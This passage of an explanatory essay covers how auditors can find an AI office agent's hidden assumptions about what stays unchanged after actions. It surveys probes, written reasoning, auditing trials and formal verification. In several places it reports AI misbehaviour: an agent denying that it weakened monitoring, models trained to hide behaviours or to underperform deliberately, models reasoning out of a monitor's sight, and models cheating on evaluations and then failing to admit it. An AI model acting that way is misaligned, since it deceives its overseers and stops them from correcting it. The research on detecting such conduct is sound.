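The figure of 0.9 somewhat overstates the probes' accuracy. According to an appendix, the local probes found 63 per cent of the objects that were in the box, and only 57 per cent of their reports were correct. Probes at earlier points in the text did much worse. At the box number in each operation, where a model that updated as it read might store the box's new contents, CodeLlama's probes found 29 per cent of the objects, and 13 per cent of their reports were correct. The researchers also found no sign that the model works through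 the operations one by one in successive layers after it reaches the question. They concluded that it combines the relevant pieces in parallel.

This seems to contradict the beaker experiment, where probes found a beaker's final contents at the words that first described it. The results may differ because the models process text differently. BART and T5 encode a passage in both directions, so the activations at an early word can reflect a later instruction. The three models in the boxes task, like most current chat models, process text from left to right, so later words can't affect the activations at earlier ones.

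If the office agent works like CodeLlama, its activations hold no complete record of the report's assumed state after archiving. It might compute an answer about the link only when a question or task requires one. An auditor would also be unable to check each step of a sequence, as successor state axioms allow, because a model that combines all the steps at once has no intermediate states to inspect. The experiment makes a stored state less likely but doesn't rule it out, since linear probes at selected words could have missed a state that the model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over many words.

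### A tag that removes an object everywhere

The researchers next studied how the models carry out each operation. When an object is put into a box, CodeLlama uses much the same mechanism as for the boxes' original contents, tying the object to the box's number. Removal was harder to study because a correct answer leaves the object out. Tang and colleagues note that standard tools such as activation patching aren't designed to capture the absence of a signal.

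They therefore compared the score the model gave an object as its next word with and without a sentence removing that object. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, probably because it made clearer that the answer would be an object. The removed object's score rose much less, so it fell behind the others. Surprisingly, it also fell behind when the sentence removed it from a box the question wasn't about, so the model seemed to be suppressing the object in general.

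Probes supported this idea. The researchers trained 700 of them, one for each box-object pair, to classify the object as in the box, removed from it, or never there. In a sentence that removes the jar from Box 2, for example, the probes could detect the removal at both the word "jar" and the number 2. Overall, they were more accurate at the number, where the model has processed both the object and the box.

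The researchers then took 100 texts that the model had answered correctly and erased the removal signal from the activations, either at the object or at the box number. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again. Erasing it at the box number made no difference. So CodeLlama relies on a *remove tag* attached to the object, and the tag doesn't specify a box. An auditor who had trained a probe only at the box number would have found accurate information about which object had left which box. The model wasn't using that information, but the auditor could easily have concluded from it that the model removes objects correctly.

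Existing tests had missed the flaw because no two objects in the original task have the same name. If the only jar leaves Box 2, a model that removes jars from every box still gives the right answer. An office agent with the same mechanism might delete a file called "Quarterly report" from the Drafts folder and then treat a file of the same name in the Current folder as gone too. This would violate the frame axiom that deleting a file from one folder does not affect files of the same name in other folders.

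### Three failures the mechanism predicted

Tang and colleagues worked out where a remove tag without a box should cause errors, and wrote 300 texts for each of three situations:

| Situation | What the model should answer | CodeLlama-13B drops the object | Llama-3.1-70B drops the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text says to remove the hat from Box 0 | Box 3 still contains the hat | 84% | 49% |
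| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3; the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still contains a pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | Box 0 contains the peach | 62% | 1% |

The errors about the hat and the pill are false changes. The error about the peach is a missed change, since the model still treats the peach as absent after someone has put it back.

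The hat is the weakest of these examples, even though it has the highest failure rates. Box 0 contains no hat, so the instruction makes no sense, and a human reader might assume that the writer confused the box numbers and meant the hat in Box 3. The pill example isn't open to that reading, and the larger model still got it wrong more than a quarter of the time.

CodeLlama also leaves objects out of its answers for other reasons, so the tag need not be responsible for every failure. To check, the researchers erased the tag in the texts where the object had wrongly disappeared. In the best layer for each case, this brought back the hat in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures and the pill in 73 per cent. The figures for Llama were 59 and 74 per cent. Erasing the tag restored the peach in only 24 per cent of CodeLlama's failures, presumably because the model must also get the order of the two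 operations right. (Llama's figure of 50 per cent for the peach rests on a handful of failures.)

This repair wouldn't be safe to apply everywhere. In ordinary removals, erasing the same tag makes the model list an object that has been removed, so a developer who always erased it would replace false changes with missed ones. The repair works only if somebody already knows which removals the model got wrong. Tang and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They also didn't find the rest of the removal mechanism, including a weaker component that seems to take account of the box.

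All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and CodeLlama is poor at the task. When only one operation affected a box and the box wasn't empty, CodeLlama listed exactly the right objects 12.6 per cent of the time. Many of the experiments therefore used only texts for which its first word was correct. Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.3 per cent on texts with one relevant operation when the prompt included two worked examples. However, the failure rates in the table come from prompts without examples, and there are signs that examples change the mechanism. The researchers found signs of the general suppression in most of the other models they checked, which came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. It is unknown whether current leading models have it. Good results on ordinary stories wouldn't show whether they do, because such stories rarely contain two objects with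 the same name. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even very small models can outperform people at following entities through naturalistic narratives.

The study is still the best example of what looking inside a model can add to an audit. Anyone could have written the text about the two pills and run it without access to the model's activations, but nobody had included it in the earlier tests. The researchers learned which question to ask from the mechanism, and a tester who relies on targeted tests lacks that guidance.

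### Telling apart models that pass the same tests

Models that pass the same tests can work differently, and Li, Guo and Andreas found such a difference in the activations. They trained small language models to track the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements and to give the order after each one. Many other state-tracking problems can be converted into the five-object version.

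Before examining the models, the researchers wrote down four algorithms that could solve the problem, and worked out what probes and patching would show for each. A model that simulated the rearrangements one at a time, for instance, would handle one more of them in each layer. Their models showed no sign of this. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. In layer l, the activations at position t then represent the combined effect of the last 2ˡ rearrangements,

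$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_{t-1}\, a_t,$$

so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100. The other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the exact order by a similar process of combination.

Models of both kinds learned to solve sequences of about the length they had trained on. The models that used only the pairing method generally handled longer sequences before their accuracy collapsed. Which method a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of its training examples. A probe could distinguish the two kinds without any long sequences, because the odd-or-even information was readable in the early layers of one kind and not the other. The researchers could also push models towards the odd-or-even method by first training them to predict that information alone.

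So an auditor with access to activations can sometimes detect a difference that a standard test set would not reveal. Li, Guo and Andreas had two advantages that an auditor of an office agent would lack: a short list of candidate algorithms, each with a known signature, and models that did only one thing. They leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

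### When a model's answers differ from its activations

An agent's answers about itself can be false, as when one of OpenAI's agents denied weakening the company's monitoring. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether a model's activations can remain accurate even when its answers are false.

The researchers gave Tulu-2-13b short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, and tried to recover the six facts in logical form, such as *LivesIn(Carol, Italy)*. One set of probes recognised names, countries, occupations and foods at individual words. To match each attribute to the right person, the researchers looked for a part of the activations that is similar for words that belong together, such as "Carol" and "Italy". They found that 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions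 were enough to capture this connection.

The researchers then told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and compared its answers with the probes. The figures are the percentage of texts for which all six facts came out right:

| Texts | Answers, normal prompt | Probes, normal prompt | Answers, told to give the opposite | Probes, told to give the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
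| Simple sentences | 100 | 97 | 7 | 98 |
| Short stories | 93 | 55 | 4 | 55 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40 | 26 | 6 | 24 |

The instruction badly degraded the model's answers but barely affected the probes. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish. It then never answered correctly on Spanish text, but the facts the probes recovered still overlapped with the true ones by 68 per cent on average. The probes got the complete set of facts right only 9 per cent of the time.

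When the model was honest, the probes were no better than asking it, and often worse. They are useful when a model's answers differ from what it has taken in. They also produce a list of sentences such as *InFolder(report, Current)*, which is close to what an auditor of the office wants. However, the facts in these texts never change. Feng and colleagues leave state changes to later work, and the boxes task shows why they are difficult. In a model that reads from left to right, a probe applied to the words that place the report in the Current folder would give the same reading after the report is archived as before.

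### What a probe cannot find

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Feng and colleagues had to choose in advance which names, countries, occupations and foods their probes could recognise, with between 14 and 60 possible values in each group. In the office, the auditor needs labelled examples for each fluent, so a fluent missing from the auditor's list gets no probe, just as ONCOCIN's tables had no column for a condition that no rule mentioned.

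Non-change may also leave nothing in the model to detect, a difficulty that probably matters more for persistence assumptions than for any other kind of belief. The remove tag was a response to the word "remove", but a sentence that says the agent archived the report doesn't mention links. If the model takes the link to be unaffected, it may do nothing about the link when it processes that sentence, so there will be no tag to find. There would also be no tag if the model had no expectation about links. Activation patching doesn't help to distinguish these cases, because it transplants a difference between two runs, and an action that leaves the link alone produces no difference to transplant.

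An auditor might try to avoid this problem by looking only for expected changes. If probes detected eight changes across the six office actions, the auditor could treat the other 52 pairs as assumed unchanged, just as STRIPS does with anything missing from its lists. This inference works only for fluents that have a probe, and the auditor has to show separately for each fluent that its probe would have responded to an expected change.

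Researchers can also append a question about the link to the text and read the activations at the end of the question. The question can prompt the model to work out an answer, but this is close to asking the model directly, and it doesn't show what the agent assumes when nobody asks. An agent that copies the link into an email may never compute whether it works. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) distinguishes a general picture of the world, which helps to predict what comes next, from one that contains only what the current goal requires. Tang and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that models tend to compute only the second kind. If so, the agent would represent the state of the link only if it treated a working link as part of its task.

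### Trials of auditors with and without access to activations

Researchers can test directly whether access to a model's internals makes auditors more successful by training a model to have a hidden fault and seeing who finds it. In a 2025 trial by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was connected with exploiting its reward system. In another trial the same year, auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such trials are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

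Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. In each run, the agent investigated one model, using either conversation alone or conversation plus one other tool, and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

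With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most successful tools didn't use activations. They had a second model write many varied prompts for techniques such as making the target continue a raw text, and raised success to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered activations had mixed results:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, with the milder training against confession, such tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average.
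- On models that had learned from example conversations, with the same milder training, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by nearly four percentage points.

The investigating agent caused some of these failures. One tool pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A human expert or a stronger model might have made better use of the clue. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the fault. In its models, which had biases in clinical decisions, all three methods that used internals helped an auditing agent find racial biases, but altering the activations made the agent less likely to find age biases.

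None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench concerns persistence. Most are habits or loyalties, which show up as odd replies once the auditor raises the right subject. A false default about links would produce answers that look ordinary and sensible, and the auditor would have to know the file store to recognise them as false. It would be easier to find in one respect, because nobody would have trained the agent to hide it. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours researchers add in a short burst of extra training may be easier to detect than those that arise more diffusely, as most learned defaults probably do. Researchers could train a model to have the default that links survive archiving and run the same kind of trial, but no one appears to have done so.

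### Written reasoning as a partial record

Many current models write out reasoning before they act, and an auditor can read it without probes. If the office agent writes "the link should still work after archiving" and then sends the email, the auditor has strong evidence of the assumption behind the failure. If it writes nothing about the link, the auditor learns little, because models don't have to write down everything they compute.

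Models can now do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Expecting a link to survive takes a person no noticeable time, so even the earlier models would not have needed to write that expectation down.

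AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats reasoning text as one of the main things a monitor can check, alongside the agent's actions, and warns that several of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In tests with explicit instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models are also better at doing so, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. But a mistaken assumption about links would give an agent no motive to conceal anything.

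Gaps in the record appear even where the agent has done something notable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests of cheating on cybersecurity tasks, some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that the monitors flagged. When the testers asked the models afterwards, they identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. An assumption that nothing has happened to a link is far less notable than a broken rule, so it may be even less likely to appear in the record.

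Written reasoning can show an auditor the intermediate states that probes failed to find in the model's activations. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps also helps models track objects, because each step then covers a shorter stretch of text and the signals have less time to fade. When a model writes down the contents of a box after every operation, the auditor can compare each written state with the real one, as long as the model keeps writing them and acts on what it has written.

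## Experiments that write the assumptions down again

If the office agent writes out the state of the file store after every action, an auditor can read its persistence assumptions as they arise. But the agent might write one thing and act on another. An auditor could test this directly by changing the record, for example from "the public link works" to "the public link is dead", and watching what the agent does next. If the agent stops sending the link, it is acting on the record. If it sends the link anyway, it is making that decision in some other way. Nobody seems to have run this test on persistence assumptions. However, researchers have built several systems that keep a learned model and put some of its assumptions in readable form, and in some of them the design determines whether the system acts on what it writes.

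### Making the model write out every state

ProRAC, the method that Wu and Liu developed for questions about what is true after a series of actions, works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the starting state, the actions and the question from the text of a problem.
2. For each action, a new call gives the model the current state, the action and a description of the domain. The model checks whether the action is possible and then writes out the resulting state of every object.
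3. A last call compares the question with the final state.

People wrote the English domain descriptions by hand. Each one explains the domain in general terms, lists the properties that objects can have, and gives the preconditions and effects of every action. The description of a freight depot states that hoists and pallets have fixed locations, but not that crates stay where they are when a truck drives off without them. The model therefore still supplies most of the persistence assumptions. In the constraint-driven test by Liu and colleagues, anything the model left out carried over automatically, but here it has to write every unchanged entry again.

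Each call receives the written state instead of the earlier text, so an edit to this record would carry into the next call. If an auditor changed the link to "dead" after the second action, the third call would start from a dead link. The model could still misread the state within a call, but it would have no other account of what had happened.

Wu and Liu tried the method on the planning puzzles of Handa and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of true-or-false questions that three models got right, first when they answered directly and then with ProRAC:

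| Model | Effects of actions, Mystery domain | Complete states, Visitall domain | Effects of actions, Grippers domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 → 91.3 | 80.0 → 53.3 | 90.4 → 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2 → 100 | 73.3 → 69.2 | 90.4 → 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2 → 65.2 | 66.7 → 60.0 | 84.6 → 59.6 |

The groups are small, with about 23 questions on effects in Mystery and 15 on states in Visitall, judging by the percentages. GPT-4o's drop from 80 to 53.3 per cent therefore probably means four fewer correct answers. Wu and Liu also found wrong answers in the benchmark's key and corrected those they noticed, but could not check every answer. Still, the two larger models improved in most of the groups, while the smallest often did worse.

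Visitall problems begin with a complete list of which locations connect to which, and Wu and Liu suspect that the length of this list made it hard for the models to update the state. The connections never change, so the models were copying the same facts after every action. Copying errors become more likely as the state gets larger. If a model copies each entry correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of copying a 1,000-entry state without error, and about a 37 per cent chance of doing so after each of ten actions. A program that follows the STRIPS convention makes no copying errors.

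Wu and Liu read through the wrong answers and related them to the three classic problems, without counting how many belonged to each:

- *Frame problem.* After an action, the model sometimes changed the state of an unrelated object, and sometimes failed to change a related one. In other words, it made both false changes and missed changes.
- *Ramification problem.* When someone lifts a block off another and puts it on the table, both blocks have nothing on top of them. The model recorded this for the block that moved but not for the one underneath.
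- *Qualification problem.* The model overlooked that an action's conditions were met, or added conditions that the description doesn't contain. GPT-4o mini did the latter most often.

Written states make such errors easier to trace, because an auditor can look for the first state that is wrong. A simple program could do much of this by comparing each state with the next and flagging any difference the domain description doesn't account for. Wu and Liu did not add such a check. The check would catch a model that lost a review date while renaming a report, but not the dead link, since the office designer's description of archiving doesn't mention links either.

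Models that write out states without this arrangement can ignore those states. Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, gave several models variations on McCarthy's puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra often produced plans in which the cannibals outnumbered the missionaries. Even when they wrote down the state in which this happened, they carried on with the plan. Of 39 such violations, 35 came in the first three steps. A reader could find the mistake from the written record. Ishay and Lee ran these tests in May 2024. In September they tested a newer model, o1-preview, which broke the rule less often.

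### A record that a script keeps

A script can keep the record for the agent. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 100 tasks that require matching changes in several files, such as renaming a function everywhere it occurs. The agent could see only its five latest observations, while a successful run took about 46 actions, so most of its edits had dropped out of view by the end. The researchers wrote a script that listed every edit by file and line number and added the list to each prompt.

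With the list, the agent solved 43.9 per cent more tasks in relative terms, averaged over three styles of instruction. Without the list, it had solved between 12 and 27 per cent of tasks, so the gain is roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. According to the paper's text, the version with the list ran on GPT-4o, but according to a figure caption, both versions ran on GPT-4. If the models were different, some of the gain may come from the model rather than the list. The researchers also added parts of earlier observations to the record, which could have helped by itself.

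The result is still some evidence that a written record affects what an agent does. In one run, a separate notice next to the list showed that another user had edited a file, and the agent decided to look at that edit after finishing its own. An office agent could use the same kind of notice when a colleague changes a shared folder.

For an auditor, though, such a list is a different kind of evidence from the states in ProRAC. A script compiles it from the agent's commands, so it is accurate but, like any log, contains nothing about what the agent believes.

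### Theories that a language model drafts for a solver

In a third arrangement, the model writes a theory of the domain and a logical reasoner derives all the conclusions. The written assumptions then fully determine the answer, so an auditor only has to check whether the model wrote the right ones.

Ishay and Lee built such a system on BC+, a formal language for describing actions. A fluent declared as an *inertialFluent* keeps its value unless a rule changes it, so an auditor can list the persistence assumptions by reading the declarations. Under the checklist in the system's prompt, the model should declare ordinary fluents this way. As in STRIPS, if the model omits an action's effect on one of these fluents, the description implies that the action leaves the fluent unchanged.

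The model, o1-preview, first drafted the vocabulary, then the relevant knowledge in English, and then the rules. The reasoner ran the theory on the puzzle and on a few test questions that the model had also written, and the model revised the theory in the light of the output. Ishay and Lee examined the theories by hand before and after this revision, for 17 versions of McCarthy's puzzle and 13 other puzzles:

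| Kind of fault | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| missing or faulty declarations | 32 | 12 |
| missing rules | 16 | 12 |
| wrong or unwarranted rules | 15 | 13 |
| faulty questions to the reasoner | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 42 |

Revision corrected most of the faulty declarations, which often make the reasoner stop with an error message. It supplied only a quarter of the missing rules. A theory that lacks a rule may still run without an error, and the model that omitted the rule also writes the test questions. After revision, 15 of the 30 theories gave the right answer without help.

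Judging by the descriptions in the paper's appendix, three of the 12 missing rules are effects of actions. In one version of the puzzle, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. The model's theory had no fluent for where the rowers are, so it had no rule that crossing the river moves them. The office designer would make the same omission by never thinking of public links. Another theory contained a false change. Its default that sudoku cells are empty allowed the given numbers to disappear later, which made an unsolvable puzzle come out as solvable.

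Ishay and Lee noticed these faults because they knew what the answers should be. Each faulty theory needed two or three small changes on average, after which the reasoner gave the right answer. By contrast, 50 rounds of pointing out mistakes to GPT-4 produced no correct plan. Current models would surely do better on the puzzles, but correcting a written theory has the further advantage that the reasoner applies the correction to every later question.

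More recent work tests whether a model can find an omission in somebody else's theory. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses 12 standard planning domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. PDDL, the usual language for such domains, computes the next state with the STRIPS formula. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher had models propose repairs and compared these with the actual faults.

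| Method | Actual faults found | Proposed repairs that were right | Tests passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, which saw only the faulty domain | 83% | 93% | 82% |
| a symbolic program that looks for the smallest repair to pass all tests | 41% | 69% | 100% |

GLM 5.2 found most of the faults from the names of the actions and fluents alone. The symbolic program passed every test and still missed more than half of the faults, because many different theories pass the same tests. So a model's general knowledge can help find faults that tests miss. But in one domain GLM's repairs passed only 6 per cent of the tests, and the best model with the tests in its prompt averaged 92 per cent. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that such repairs need a symbolic check.

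The domains are public, so the models may have memorized some of them. The scores also don't separate missing effects from other faults. More importantly, the effects in these domains are the ones a reader would expect from the action names. "Archive", by contrast, doesn't suggest a dead link, and a model that had learned about file stores where links survive would have no basis for proposing one.

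A planner gives little help in finding unlisted side effects. *UniDomain* (2025), which has models learn planning domains for robots from demonstrations, reports that 39 per cent of its failed domains lacked a necessary action. Its automatic checks caught and corrected all of these, along with syntax errors and contradictions. A missing action is easy to notice because the planner can't reach the goal without it. But if the theory leaves out a side effect, such as the damage that archiving does to links, the planner finds a plan for archiving the report and emailing the link more easily than it would with the correct theory.

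### Frame clauses in program specifications

Programmers who prove their code correct have dealt with the same omission for decades. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, brought the frame problem from AI into this field. The usual specification of a procedure has preconditions, which must hold when it starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. Here is one for archiving, followed by a program:

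```
archive(report)
    ensures  report.folder = Archive  and  report.editable = false

    report.folder   := Archive
    report.editable := false
    report.readers  := {}
```

The last line removes every colleague from the access list. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification, accepts this program because both postconditions hold at the end. A *frame clause* closes the gap:

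```
    modifies  report.folder, report.editable
```

The verifier now rejects the program because its last line writes to something outside the list. Listing two names protects the report's other eight fluents. The closed-world rule of Pysklo and colleagues provides the same protection for a finished run, whereas a frame clause applies before the program runs and covers every possible input.

Languages treat a missing clause differently. In ACSL, a specification language for C, a function without one may change anything. A verifier can then prove almost nothing about what stayed the same after a call to that function, as with a missing frame axiom in classical logic. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, a method without a *modifies* clause may not change any object that already existed. This resembles the STRIPS convention, except that Dafny catches a wrong omission, because the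 verifier checks the method's code and rejects it if it changes such an object. A Dafny clause can still be too broad. The program above passes if its clause lists the whole report instead of particular fields.

The comparison also covers only the code. Suppose the archiving program moves the file and the link breaks because it still points to the old address. The program never writes to the link, so it satisfies a frame clause that leaves links out. To catch the error, someone would have to think to define a working link in the specification as one whose address matches the file's location.

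Language models can now write such specifications, but they often get the frame clause wrong. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) examined 84 C functions from real systems, including small operating systems and a program that reads security certificates. Preguss, an earlier tool that combines a language model with program analysis, wrote an error-free frame for only 28 of them, even though the verifier completed 94 per cent of the proofs required for Preguss's specifications. An auditor who looked only at the proportion of completed proofs would have missed these errors.

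Of the 56 failures, 51 were missing or incomplete clauses. Zhou and colleagues require each clause to list both what the function changes and the inputs on which each changed value depends. Some of the 51 may have listed the changes correctly and omitted only the dependencies, so we can't conclude that Preguss left out the basic clause in most cases.

One of their examples is a function that adds two numbers from a list and stores the sum in a place that the caller chooses. It works in two steps:

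1. It copies the first number to the chosen place.
2. It adds the second number to what is there.

Preguss's specification states that only the chosen place changes, and the verifier proves this completely. But a caller can choose the place where the second number is stored. If the list contains 3 and 5, step 1 then overwrites the 5 with a 3, and the function stores 6 instead of 8. Step 2 relies on an unwritten persistence assumption that step 1 leaves the second number unchanged. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 came from the same kind of assumption. The remedy for Preguss's specification is a precondition that the two places don't overlap.

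AutoFraming derives the frame from a conventional analysis of the code instead of having the language model write it. The analysis works out which places the function writes to, which inputs matter and which places must be separate. The model writes the rest of the specification and may not weaken the frame. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method produced error-free frames for 78 of the 84 functions, compared with 53 when the model had only the verifier's feedback. Zhou and colleagues also describe errors in reduced versions of their tool, including a clause declaring that a function changes nothing, although it writes two outputs. That clause is a false frame axiom covering every fluent, and the verifier caught it because it had the code.

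The instruction to keep the frame was not always followed. GPT-5.2 received a correct clause covering a block of 16 bytes and rewrote it as four separate pieces, matching how the code fills the block. The new clause was true, but the verifier ran out of time trying to prove it. That failure made the model's departure from the written clause visible, whereas there is usually no mechanical check to reveal when an agent departs from a sentence in its instructions.

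Two studies of Dafny show that a completed proof doesn't guarantee a correct specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced working specifications and proofs for 98.2 per cent of 110 programs, in two attempts on average. Ordinary tests exposed postconditions that were too weak, including some for code that the verifier had already accepted. *AxDafny* (2026) reports on 250 specifications that people drafted with a model's help and then reviewed. All were well formed and none was trivially true, but a language model acting as judge found 14 that didn't match the problem they were meant to describe. Neither study gives separate figures for frame clauses.

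### Rules that a program learns from examples

So far, people or language models have written the rules. *Inductive logic programming* is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The user supplies background knowledge B, positive examples and negative examples. The learner searches for rules M such that B and M together imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

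The office file store suits this method, because its state diffs are already tables of symbols. The positive examples would be cases in which a public link was dead after an action, and the negative ones cases in which it still worked. From enough of them, the learner could arrive at a rule such as

$$\text{DeadLink}(x, do(a,s)) \leftarrow a = \text{archive}(x) \wedge \text{Public}(x, s).$$

An auditor can read this rule even though nobody wrote it. A program can check whether the rules imply a requirement by adding the requirement's negation and looking for a contradiction. The auditor can correct the rules by adding or deleting a line. Three of the four audit tasks (listing, tracing and correcting) are then about as easy as with a theory written by hand, so learning alone can't explain why a language model's defaults are hard to audit.

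If no example involves archiving a report with a public link, the learner has no basis for producing the rule, and the rest of the theory will imply that the link is unchanged. A single mislabeled example can produce a completely different set of rules. Some learners also invent new predicates, whose meaning a reader has to guess. The method works only on data that are already symbolic, so an office agent could use learned rules about its file store but would still need a language model to interpret the client's email. The method has also fallen far behind neural networks on most tasks, and systems that combine the two have tended to lose the readability that made the rules attractive.

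### Letting the record decide what the agent may do

The remaining difficulty is to make an agent's actions depend on the readable theory. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general scheme for this, called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which must produce an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

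In the office, the world model could be the ten successor state axioms, and the specification could forbid any email with a dead link. The language model proposes a plan, which goes ahead only if the verifier can prove that it is safe. This arrangement would pass the editing test from the start of the section. If the auditor changes the axiom about archiving and links, the verifier blocks the email even if the language model still has its learned default.

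As with Weld and Etzioni's planner, the proof can be relied on only if the world model is accurate, so with the designer's original axiom the verifier would approve the email. The settings that worry people most, such as biology or human society, are much harder to describe than a file store. A defender of the scheme could answer that the verifier could use several candidate models and block any plan that is unsafe in at least one of them. That would help if at least one model included the effect on links, but it would also block more harmless plans.

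The Dafny results suggest that models have become good at writing proofs about short programs, but they are less reliable at writing the theory to be proved against. Half of the puzzle theories in Ishay and Lee's experiment were correct, and the best repairer in the 2026 test missed about one fault in six. Those figures come from puzzles and standard planning domains for which the researchers already had correct descriptions, and nobody has a correct description of a live file store.

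A readable theory offers one protection even when it is wrong. Before each action, a program can compute the complete state that the theory predicts, and afterwards compare it with the real one. The first time the agent archives a report, the theory predicts a working link and the file store has a dead one. If the comparison includes opening the link, it exposes the false axiom before the email goes out. An auditor could ask a language model for written predictions in the same way. But the models that Liu and colleagues tested usually got the new state wrong when something changed, so most alarms would come from the model's mistakes about the file store, and someone would have to work out which ones mattered.
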